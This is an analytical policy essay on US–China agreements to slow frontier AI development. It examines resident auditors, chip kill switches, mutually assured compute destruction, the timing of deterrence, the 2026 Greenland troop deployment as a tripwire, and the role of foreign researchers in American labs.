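*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the number of calculations used to train a model. Governments would enforce the limit by tracking chips and checking how they were used. An inspector checking that a data center had been shut down would not need to understand the research and could learn few secrets there.

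### Auditors who may not leave

The algorithmic security option comes closest to holding people hostage. Researchers and auditors would live at a secure data center, and could neither leave nor send information out. The plan includes this restriction because a person can memorize an algorithm and describe it to someone outside. Even an approved report could contain a hidden message.

Wartime Los Alamos was less strict. The army censored mail and limited travel, but Klaus Fuchs could still drive to Santa Fe to meet a Soviet courier. To stop someone like him, an AI research center would have to keep its staff inside until their knowledge was out of date.

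The confinement is meant to protect secrets and would do little to make the host keep its promise. If the United States broke the agreement, it could release its own researchers from an American center and keep the Chinese auditors there.

The location of the data centers could change this. Plan A suggests that the United States build new ones in Mongolia, within easy reach of China. If some of America's best AI researchers were confined there, the United States would be risking people it badly wanted back, although China might want to keep them for what they knew.

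Auditors who may not send information out also can't easily report that the host has broken the agreement. The plan acknowledges that governments would have to trust the auditors inside, because outsiders would know too little to supervise the work. The auditors would therefore need the authority to stop a training run themselves.

Foreign auditors who sent no word home would make a weaker tripwire. If the host locked them in a room, their government might not find out for weeks, and the public at home would not know to be angry. One remedy would be for the auditors to send a fixed daily message that meant only that they were free to do their work. Their government would investigate if the message did not arrive. However, the host could force an auditor to send it, or blame a missed message on a technical fault.

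Some readers of Plan A wanted more secrecy than it proposes. One, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, suggested making it a crime to spread advanced AI knowledge and allowing only researchers with security clearances to learn it. Under those rules, the reader wrote, Chinese officials and researchers would be "a constant presence in US AI labs", and Americans would be in Chinese ones.

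Another reader asked how such an arrangement could remain stable. If a lab discovered a way to build superintelligence with very few chips, the resident officials would tell both governments, and each could then use the method in secret. The first reader replied that the restrictions were mainly meant to gain time, and that this discovery would probably be fatal even if only Washington and Beijing had it.

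That exchange shows a risk of resident observers that did not arise with garrisons. An observer in an AI lab may learn what his own government needs to cheat, whereas guarding West Berlin did not teach a soldier how to conquer it.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A relies on a different penalty. It expects the world to keep building data centers during the slowdown, which would make a later race more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and that Plan A estimates each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

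Under mutually assured compute destruction, the United States and China could each destroy the data centers the other had built since the agreement. Kokotajlo wants them to do this only if the agreement collapses. The destruction would return both countries to roughly the number of chips they had at the start. He suggests two methods and would use both.

In the first method, each country would design its new chips to run only while they receive coded messages from the other. If China stopped sending the codes, the American chips would stop working. In the second, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its new ones in Canada, so that each could seize the other's. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips rather than let an enemy have them.

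He prefers these sites because attacking them would be less likely to start a major war. If China had to fire missiles at data centers in Northern Virginia, it would be bombing the suburbs of Washington. When his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, doubted that Canadians would agree to this, he said other countries could take Canada's place. A country like Mongolia might want the data centers because they would give it some influence over AI, including the ability to destroy the data centers itself.

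In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the arrangement a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the idea that states will sabotage any rival that seems about to dominate the world with AI. Choussat and Khoja's fallback also depends on sabotage. But a country that agreed to compute destruction would limit its own freedom to act by giving its rival the means to hurt it, as medieval kings did when they handed over their sons as hostages.

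### Why chips may make better hostages than engineers

Williamson's ideal hostage for preventing false accusations was one that the giver valued highly and the holder did not. A chip with a foreign kill switch comes close. The United States could lose a large part of its economy if its chips stopped working, but China could not use them to train anything. A data center in Mongolia is less suitable, because China would gain an intact supercomputer if its soldiers arrived before the staff could wreck it.

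Chips would also become more valuable as AI did. A few dozen engineers would matter about as much to Washington in 2035 as in 2030, while the advantage from breaking the agreement might have grown enormously. New chips would increase both that advantage and what the United States stood to lose.

The threat is also easier to believe, because switching off chips need not directly kill anyone, though it could if hospitals or power grids depended on them. China would only have to stop sending messages, not attack anything, and the United States would then have to find a way to keep its chips running.

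A host can't expel a kill switch in its chips as it could a foreign engineer, but it could try to remove the switch secretly. Forethought lists this among the ways that compute destruction might fail. Preventing it would require foreign inspectors at the companies that design the chips and the factories that make them. These inspectors could be quite useful without being valuable hostages themselves, because they would be checking that the chips could still be destroyed and so still served as hostages.

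Still, chips fall short of Williamson's ideal because the two countries are rivals. China would gain nothing from owning a disabled American chip, but it might gain from the United States having fewer working ones. Suppose China would lose 100 and the United States 300 if all the new data centers were destroyed. If China counted 40 percent of the American loss as its own gain, it would gain 120 and come out 20 ahead, so it would benefit from destroying them even if the United States had not broken any rule. If it counted only 20 percent, it would gain 60 and end up 40 worse off. China would be a trustworthy holder only if it lost more from the destruction of its own data centers than it gained from the American loss.

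The plan's projections suggest that the United States would be more tempted than China. In 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's computing power and China 20 percent. Forethought notes that each country could also keep some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the agreement. The United States would have 80 percent of the stored chips and China 8 percent. If everything else were destroyed, China's computing power would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it.

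China would thus have more to fear than the United States from a breakdown. This is a serious weakness in the arrangement as a way to restrain the leading AI state, because China would have to accept a much worse position in the race that followed if it punished the United States for defecting.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Forethought's greatest worry about the plan is that the United States could break the agreement and expect China to do nothing. Under nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation. By the same logic, China would refrain from destroying American data centers because the United States would destroy Chinese ones in return.

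Rodriguez put a similar objection to Kokotajlo, who agreed that the losses would be huge and said they were supposed to be. Kokotajlo does not want countries destroying each other's data centers over a tariff, so the punishment has to hurt the country that carries it out. A country would then use it only to stop something worse, such as a rival about to disempower it completely.

Whether his answer works depends on how much destroying the data centers would reduce the danger to China. Suppose destroying them would bring China 100 units of harm, and China sees a 30 percent chance that an American superintelligence would do it 1,000 units of harm. If the destruction cut that chance to 15 percent, China's expected harm from the superintelligence would fall by 150 units, so it should go ahead. But the Americans might have copied their best model to another site first. If the chance then fell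 only to 25 percent, the expected harm would fall by 50 units, which is less than the harm China would bring on itself.

The threat may also have to cover more than data centers. Forethought argues that a country with intact chip factories and billions of robots could quickly rebuild, so the plan would let the rival destroy these too. Carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Forethought points out that the chip company Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to lift some export controls, and expects far greater pressure against a measure like this one.

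Delay would weaken the threat further. If an intelligence explosion took only days, the defector might finish it while its rival was still debating. The defector could also fly in troops to defend its data centers. Forethought suggests banning each country's military from the area around its own sites abroad, and letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval when they detect a violation.

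An automatic response would be a purer tripwire than the Berlin garrison, because no president could lose their nerve and decide that the provocation was not worth a war. But a president also couldn't stop the response to a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm were 1 percent each year, the chance of at least one in a decade would be nearly 10 percent, and few governments would risk most of their economy at those odds.

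Kokotajlo concedes governments might sometimes lose their nerve. He imagines a new American president who believes researchers have made superintelligence safe and decides to build it. Other countries are unsure, but not frightened enough to destroy their own economies, so they let it happen. He still thinks this would be better than having no agreement, because the world would have had several extra years to study the risks.

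Forethought leans toward banning new data centers and letting algorithms improve slowly instead. This would leave fewer chips to hold hostage, but a defector would also gain less because it could not move as fast. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but he worries that nobody can undo the invention of an algorithm the way a country can destroy a chip.

### Disputes, coercion and unclear triggers

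*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for explaining how the two countries could ruin each other but not how they would settle a disagreement. In one example from the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI systems that keep learning as they work. American regulators consider this dangerous, but Chinese regulators don't. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and after exchanging threats they agree to ban the technology in both countries.

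The critic argues that an agreement should narrow the range of things countries can fight about, as the World Trade Organization's procedures for settling disputes are supposed to do. Leaders would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy if verbal protest were the only step before destruction. The critic also doubts that a dispute procedure would be easy to add, because an agreement with only two members has nobody to break a tie, and neither country would want to give a third that power.

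One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea. Even without one, the author added, transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation. That may be true, but it doesn't show that either government would sign the plan.

A country might also use the threat to get something unrelated to AI. The critic suggests that China could trigger the destruction because its economy depended less on AI chips than America's. China might in turn worry about an unstable American president. Kokotajlo's reply to Rodriguez partly answers this concern, since a country would rarely destroy its own data centers to win a trade dispute. But the reply depends on both countries suffering on a similar scale. The less dependent country would lose less by carrying out a threat, and might get concessions without having to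 do so.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman calls the exposed data centers "economic hostages" and compares them unfavorably with nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. A country that feared losing its data centers might strike first while it still had something to bargain with, or in response to a false alarm. A kill switch could reduce this danger if a foreign government held it and the first strike could not reach that government.

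The last objection is that a breach would be hard to identify, because experts disagree about which AI experiments are dangerous. During the Cold War, radar stations could detect approaching missiles, and each side knew that the other could do this. The critic asks how well deterrence would have worked if a panel of quarreling experts had been needed to decide whether anyone had launched.

Kokotajlo says his greatest concern is that regulators could misjudge a project. He argues that any plan to build superintelligence carries the same risk, and that Plan A at least gives regulators more time and information. Rival companies could examine a project and argue that it was unsafe, much as opposing lawyers do in court. He says anyone who thinks the risk is still too high should support a complete shutdown. He would use ordinary diplomatic pressure, such as tariffs, for disagreements that don't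 justify destroying data centers.

The kill switches might allow smaller penalties, which would help against salami tactics. If a chip could restart when the codes resumed, China could respond to a minor violation by switching off 1 percent of American chips for a day. It would be much more likely to do that than to destroy all of them. But small shutdowns would also make coercion over unrelated issues easier, which Kokotajlo wants to avoid.

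### Foreign access to AI labs in 2026

Existing arrangements are much more limited. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested some American models before release. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The companies gave the testers access voluntarily. A foreign government can learn from such tests what a model is able to do, but not what else the company is training.

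A company that withdrew this access would lose some useful testing and might get bad publicity. It would not be breaking a treaty, and Britain, as an ally, has little wish to punish an American company. The arrangement is therefore weak evidence about whether observers could restrain a lab in a rival state.

Many Chinese nationals also work at American AI companies as ordinary employees. Choussat and Khoja mention them as possible targets for Chinese spy agencies. Expelling them would hurt the companies, because others would have to take over their research. Losing inspectors who only read logs would hurt much less. A host might be slower to remove foreigners who also did useful work, although the United States managed without the British at Los Alamos once their main work was done.

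Any American promise to admit inspectors would need an agency able to carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models, deciding on their release or negotiating with China about the risks. A June 2026 executive order started a classified evaluation process focused on cybersecurity, but companies do not have to take part. Responsibility for AI is divided in China too.

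The US and Chinese governments began talking about AI risks in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in September, and at their summit in Washington later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to create one. Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next talks were due at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week.

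The published U.S.-China plans cover warnings and testing methods, not resident inspectors. Each country would decide when to send a warning. As of November 17, neither had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

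*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that Bessent left chip export controls out of the discussion when he made his September proposal. This may have made it easier to agree on an alert system. An agreement to admit inspectors would be harder to separate from chips, since Choussat and Khoja propose using the chip supply to punish a country that expels the inspectors.

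## Whether a leading AI state could remove or ignore observers

If the United States admitted Chinese observers to its leading AI companies and later wanted to break the agreement, it would have four choices: expel the observers, restrict them to unimportant work, move the important work elsewhere, or break the agreement in front of them. Beijing would learn something different in each case and have a different amount of time to respond.

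### Four ways around the observers

Expelling the observers is the quickest choice. Beijing would know within hours, but it might not know whether Washington was planning to cheat, since a host could also expel observers over a spying case or a trade dispute. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Washington plans to cheat this year, and that a cheating host would expel the observers 80 percent of the time and an honest one 10 percent. After an expulsion, Beijing should put the chance of cheating at about 47 percent, which may be too low to justify sabotage or a trade war. If honest hosts expelled observers only 2 percent of the time, the figure would be about 82 percent.

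An agreement can make honest hosts less likely to expel observers by giving them an easier way to deal with a problem. For example, it could let the host reject any individual observer as long as a replacement started within a week. A host that sent everyone home would then have few innocent explanations. Beijing could respond at once with sanctions or a cyberattack it had already prepared, but it would no longer be able to observe the lab when it most needed to.

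Restricting observers' access would be slower than removing them and harder to interpret. The observers would know they were seeing less than before, but not whether they were missing a forbidden project or an ordinary trade secret. Their government would probably protest for weeks before doing anything else.

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage suggests a measure that would help. Because a chip can do only so many calculations per second, outsiders could work out how much of a company's computing power was "spoken for" and how much was "dark compute", whose use they could not confirm. If a company had 100,000 chips and the observers could account for 97,000, a secret project there would have at most 3,000. If new restrictions meant they could account for only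 60,000, Beijing could treat the fall itself as a breach without having to guess at the company's motives.

If the host moved the important work elsewhere, the observers would have full access to a lab that no longer mattered. They might still notice that the best researchers had stopped coming in. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. But noticing that researchers are missing does not reveal where they have gone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists other ways to find a hidden project, including chip tracking, power consumption and whistleblowers. A search could take months. The move would also delay the host's work, unless it had a suitable data center ready.

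Washington's last option is to break the agreement openly. Beijing would know on the first day, and the observers could tell it how many chips the lab was using. Washington would do this only if it expected a weak response, or one that came too late. It could then use all its chips and staff without hiding anything. American officials might also claim that the training run was legal under their interpretation of the agreement, and the argument could use up the weeks Beijing needed to respond.

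A host would compare these choices and take the best one. The figures below are invented and use the same penalty of 200 as the earlier example. The host gains less if it works around the observers, because secrecy slows it down.

| Host's choice | Gain | Chance of a response | Expected penalty | Gain minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expel the observers | 100 | 45% | 90 | 10 |
| Restrict them | 60 | 20% | 40 | 20 |
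| Move the work | 70 | 35% | 70 | 0 |
| Break the agreement openly | 100 | 60% | 120 | −20 |

Here the observers deter an open breach, but the host defects anyway by restricting them. Making the response to an open breach more certain would not help, because observers deter a host only if every way around them is unprofitable. If Beijing started treating a rise in dark compute as a breach, the chance of a response to restrictions might rise to 35 percent. The host would then lose 10 by restricting the observers, so it would expel them instead.

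### How a growing lead weakens the agreement

All of these figures would change as AI improved. Fearon argued that a declining state may choose to fight early, and the political scientist Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the size and speed of the decline matter. A rising state can offer concessions to a declining one, but only from what it has now, because the declining state has no reason to believe its promises about later. If the declining state stands to lose more than its rival can concede now, no bargain will be better for both than fighting.

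For example, suppose the United States and China divide benefits worth 100 a year for ten years. China could secure half of them by confronting the United States now, but would lose 100 in the process, leaving it with 400. If it waits a year, American AI will be so far ahead that China can count on only 10 a year from then on. Even if the United States gave China all 100 in the first year, China would end up with 190, so it prefers the confrontation.

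Now suppose that China's share would fall by only five points a year. A confrontation in the second year would still leave China with 305, so Washington would have to give it only 95 in the first year to make waiting worthwhile. A slow shift therefore allows a deal that would be impossible if the shift were fast.

Observers do not remove this problem, because they do not limit what the leading state can do with its lead. They could make it worse. If Chinese observers reported that an American lab was about to pull far ahead, Beijing would have a stronger reason to act early than if it were only guessing. But they might also report that no such leap was coming, which would calm a government that feared one.

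In the condition for defection, a power shift raises G, the host's gain, because more capable AI is worth more to whoever has it. The shift may also lower R, the host's loss from a response, because the AI could help the host defend its computers and replace foreign suppliers. In the table, G rises by 25 a year and R falls by 10, with values set so that year 2 matches the earlier example. The chance of a response stays at 30 percent without observers and 55 percent with them.

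| Year | G | R | Chance of a response needed to deter | Deterred without observers? | Deterred with observers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 220 | 23% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 75 | 210 | 36% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 50% | No | Yes |
| 3 | 125 | 190 | 66% | No | No |
| 4 | 150 | 180 | 83% | No | No |
| 5 | 175 | 170 | Over 100% | No | No |

At first the host has no reason to defect, even if nobody is watching. The observers deter it from about month 7 to month 28. After that they no longer do, although they have the same access and their government is just as likely to respond. By year 5 the gain exceeds the whole penalty, so even a guaranteed response would not deter the host. If G and R changed three times as fast, the observers would matter for only about seven months.

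A host that foresaw this would not need to expel anyone in year 1, because it could comply until the observers stopped mattering and then leave the agreement. Its rival could foresee this too, and would have a reason to renegotiate or act before then.

Whether R would fall is disputed. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI might locate a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defense work. A state with such an advantage could escape nuclear retaliation and gain what they call a "strategic monopoly".

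Fearon considers this unlikely. In his chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that destroying all of a country's nuclear weapons at once would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together beforehand. The target could add decoys, choose its moves at random or hide weapons near the attacker's cities. He points out that North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against an American invasion.

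If Fearon is right, G is also smaller than it looks, because a lead in AI would not let the United States conquer China or easily coerce it over vital interests. But China's arsenal protects it from invasion better than it deters Washington from cheating. China could more plausibly punish cheating with export controls and cyberattacks, and better AI could weaken both. Fearon says AI might help one state find every intrusion in its own networks while disabling its rival's networks, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic.

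Karl Mueller, another contributor to the book, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A Chinese government that wrongly feared losing its nuclear deterrent might still attack first.

### Whether a response would come in time

A penalty has to take effect before the host gains a lead that it can no longer lose. The sending state must discover the breach, decide how to respond and wait for the response to work. Suppose Beijing would need 60 days to discover a breach without observers and 7 with them, then 14 days to decide and another 30 to slow the American project. Its response would take effect after 104 days without observers and 51 with them.

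If the host needed a year to gain a decisive lead, Beijing could respond in time with or without observers. If the host needed 90 days, Beijing could respond in time only with observers, and if the host needed 30 days, Beijing would be too late even with them. Observers therefore help most when the host needs about two to three months.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement published in November 2025, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Once AI systems could do AI research themselves, they might produce substantially superhuman AI in "months or a few years". If that took a year or more, China would have time to impose penalties and restart its own projects.

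Plan A could break down much faster. On Forethought's figures, an intelligence explosion in 2033 might take about two weeks. In the example, observers would report the breach on day 7, and the American project would finish while Beijing was still deciding what to do.

According to Forethought, a defector could also advance quickly because companies under Plan A would publish even the algorithms that regulators considered too dangerous to use. The defector could adopt all of them almost instantly, gaining a large advantage without having to discover anything. A state that expected another project to do this might be tempted to defect first.

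These estimates assume that the world keeps adding chips and banned algorithms throughout the agreement. The same observers would be more useful under the ban on new data centers that Forethought leans toward.

The host may also need more than a finished model to gain an advantage. Fearon notes that a brilliant idea for a weapon still requires factories, production processes and thousands of decisions about how to use it. A response that comes after training ends could therefore still stop the host from exploiting the model. However, cyberattacks need no factories, so the host might use a new model for those almost immediately.

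### European soldiers in Greenland

In January 2026 several European countries sent soldiers to Greenland while President Trump was threatening to take it. Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark, a NATO ally of the United States. This was a rare test of a tripwire against a stronger ally that the countries sending troops depend on for their own defense.

TWZ (2026) reported about two dozen troops in the European force, which went to Greenland for Arctic Endurance, a Danish exercise outside NATO's command. European governments said they wanted to show that they took Arctic security seriously, but a Canadian defense expert quoted in Newser's *European Troops Arrive in Greenland* called the deployment a "tripwire" to deter Trump.

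The Danish public broadcaster DR later reported that Denmark had prepared for an American attack. According to The Journal's *Denmark planned to blow up runways in Greenland if Trump followed through* (2026), Danish soldiers brought explosives and stocks of blood. Denmark had sped up its preparations after American forces abducted Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, early that month. DR's sources knew that the troops could not hold out. One source said that the United States "would have to carry out a hostile act to get Greenland".

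That is close to Schelling's argument about Berlin. European planners also wanted soldiers of as many nationalities as possible on the island. Blowing up the runways would have served a different purpose, which was to delay the Americans and make a fait accompli harder.

On January 16 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said she did not think the troops affected Trump's decisions, according to DW (2026). The next day Trump threatened tariffs on the eight countries involved (Denmark, Norway, Sweden, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Finland). The tariffs would start at 10 percent on February 1, rise to 25 percent on June 1, and last until the United States could buy Greenland. Trump complained that the eight had "journeyed to Greenland, for purposes unknown" (Fortune, 2026). The Associated Press' *In their words* (2026) reports that he indicated the tariffs were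 retaliation for the deployment.

The countries had therefore incurred a penalty by sending soldiers. The eight governments replied that the troops posed "no threat to anyone" (Dazio, Leicester and Cook, 2026, *Major U.S. allies in western Europe warn of 'dangerous downward spiral'*). Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, who is close to Trump, said Washington had misunderstood the deployment.

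The German team flew home on January 18 after 44 hours in Greenland's capital, Nuuk, according to Euromaidan Press' *First time ever* (2026). The Dutch also left after a few days. Both countries had sent people to scout for future exercises, so they may always have planned short visits, but soldiers who go home within two days can hardly serve as a tripwire.

On January 21 Trump ruled out taking Greenland by force, and hours later he dropped his threatened tariffs after talks with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte. The tariff threat had caused a mass sell-off of shares the day before, according to Fortune (2026). The Star's *Trump rules out force, tariffs, says Greenland deal framework reached* (2026) reports that Trump acknowledged investors' discomfort. The European Parliament had also frozen a trade agreement with the United States (DW, 2026), and a Reuters/Ipsos poll had found that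 only 17 percent of Americans supported Trump's effort to acquire Greenland.

We can't separate the soldiers' effect from that of the other pressures on the United States. The market losses and the frozen trade agreement look more important, because they hurt the country directly. The soldiers may have helped by turning a dispute with Denmark into one with eight countries. They also gave Trump's critics at home an example to cite. According to Dazio and colleagues, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wrote that European troops were arriving "to defend the territory from us".

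Trump signed a security agreement with the leaders of Denmark and Greenland in September. The Danish parliament approved it on November 19 by 109 votes to none, according to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026). The United States may open new bases at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, but Greenland remains under Danish control.

*Trump secures Greenland military deal* (Percival, 2026) adds that Washington will have a say over sensitive foreign investments. The agreement has no expiry date, and the parties can change it only by mutual consent. The United States thus got much of what it wanted without firing on anyone, whether or not it would otherwise have attacked.

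British or Danish observers in an American AI lab would be in a similar position to the soldiers in Greenland. Washington could punish their governments for sending them, and those governments would hesitate to retaliate against a country they relied on for protection. But the observers would be easier to remove, because they would need American visas to stay in California, whereas Trump could not send the soldiers home while Denmark wanted them in Greenland.

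The Greenland dispute also gives some evidence of how quickly a host might be punished. The European Parliament acted within days of the tariff threat, and share prices fell on the first American trading day after it. Investors can punish a host faster than governments can because they don't have to agree on a response. If they thought that expelling observers would bring export controls or sabotage, American technology shares might fall the same day. But they might instead buy shares if they concluded that the lab was about to win the race.

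### Reasons observers could still matter

The United States cannot make the best AI chips alone. Hendrycks and colleagues regard its reliance on Taiwan as a vulnerability and recommend making more chips at home. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need.

Forethought reads Plan A as implying that the world's stock of chips would grow about fivefold a year between 2030 and 2033. At that rate, if these suppliers cut off a host for a year, it would have a fifth of the chips it would otherwise have had, though it would lose little in the first few weeks.

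The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection, so they would want good evidence before cutting off an American lab and might not accept Beijing's word. Their own observers would give them that evidence. Without it, they could more easily avoid a quarrel by saying that nobody had proved a breach.

Observers from more countries would not necessarily deter more. If five governments each had a 20 percent chance of responding and decided independently, the chance that at least one would respond is about 67 percent. But if all five wait for another to go first, the chance is not much higher than 20 percent. Each would also impose only part of the total penalty. A single observer from the Netherlands, which supplies machines needed to make advanced chips, might worry Washington more than a dozen from countries that sell nothing an AI lab needs.

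Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, argue that rivals can threaten something worse than lost sales, such as covertly degrading a lab's training runs or, at the extreme, attacking its data centers. They contend that the AI powers already face this threat because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and make activity inside them more transparent.

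Observers could provide some of that transparency. A government with people inside a lab would be less likely to attack a harmless project by mistake, so the host would give up some safety by sending them home, whether or not it was cheating. In year 3 of the example, the host gains about 20 by defecting. If removing the observers added a 20 percent chance of sabotage, and sabotage meant a loss of 150, the expected loss of 30 would be enough to deter the host. In year 4 the host would gain 51 by defecting, so the same risk would not deter it.

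A frightened rival might also attack a host that had kept its word. Brundage distinguishes a pre-emptive strike from the use of force against a state that has violated a clear safety standard. Observers could help establish that a violation had occurred, which would make other countries more likely to accept the use of force as enforcement.

Fixing penalties in advance would help states respond quickly and with resolve. Brundage recommends a range of responses "with clearly specified triggers for each". His examples include tariffs, visa revocations, remotely deactivating chips and, in extreme cases, military threats. In the earlier timeline, fixed penalties could save most of the 14 days Beijing spent deciding.

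A penalty that followed every detected breach would also raise the chance of a response from 55 to 92 percent, if observers detected 92 percent of breaches as in the earlier example. The observers would then deter the host until about month 53 instead of month 28.

The penalty would still have to grow with the temptation to cheat. With a 55 percent chance of a response, the penalty, R, would have to exceed 227 in year 3 and 318 in year 5, but in the example it falls to 170 in year 5. A fine set in dollars at the start of the agreement would not keep pace with that temptation, but a penalty that took away a share of the host's computing power might, which is one attraction of mutually assured compute destruction.

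### Foreign researchers already in American labs

American companies and universities rely heavily on foreign AI researchers. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, one of the field's most prestigious conferences. Of those working at American institutions, 31 percent had earned their first degree in the United States, 27 percent in China, and 11 percent each in Europe and India.

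In the sample, 100 people had studied in China and were working in the United States in 2019. By late 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, including 41 at companies. Ten had moved to Chinese institutions and three to other countries. These figures cover conference authors, about half of whom are now in universities, so the shares at the leading labs could be quite different. A first degree is also only a rough guide to nationality.

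Losing people like these would make defection less attractive. If breaking an agreement made the United States lose the 27 percent who had studied in China, and its gain fell in proportion, G would be 73 instead of 100. With R at 200, a 37 percent chance of a response would then be enough to deter defection, instead of a chance of more than 50 percent.

But a host could break an agreement without losing the Chinese researchers. They work for their employers, not for Beijing, and most would have no obvious reason to resign over a forbidden training run. Beijing could ask them to come home, but the 87 had stayed through visa delays, suspicion of espionage and years of worsening relations. The United States would be defying China if it ignored official observers, but not if it kept employing these researchers.

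The absence of foreign staff would matter more if the host moved its work to a secret site. A classified project would probably require security clearances, which foreign citizens can rarely get. The host would have to manage without some of its best researchers or make exceptions for people its security officials distrusted. Foreign staff therefore make moving the work harder, even though none of them is there to enforce an agreement.

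Asking them to report on their employers would probably destroy this advantage. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. If Beijing used employees as informants, American officials would have more reason to suspect all of them, and companies might stop hiring them. An observer who openly works for a foreign government does not bring the same suspicion on colleagues.

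The United States may also come to depend on these researchers less. Nearly half of the authors at the 2022 conference had studied in China, but more of them seemed to be staying there. The share of all authors working at American institutions fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while China's rose from 11 to 28 percent. As AI systems take over more of the research, a lab will lose less when a person leaves. For now, a single departure can still matter. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went back to China, founded Moonshot AI, and many American startups now build on its models.
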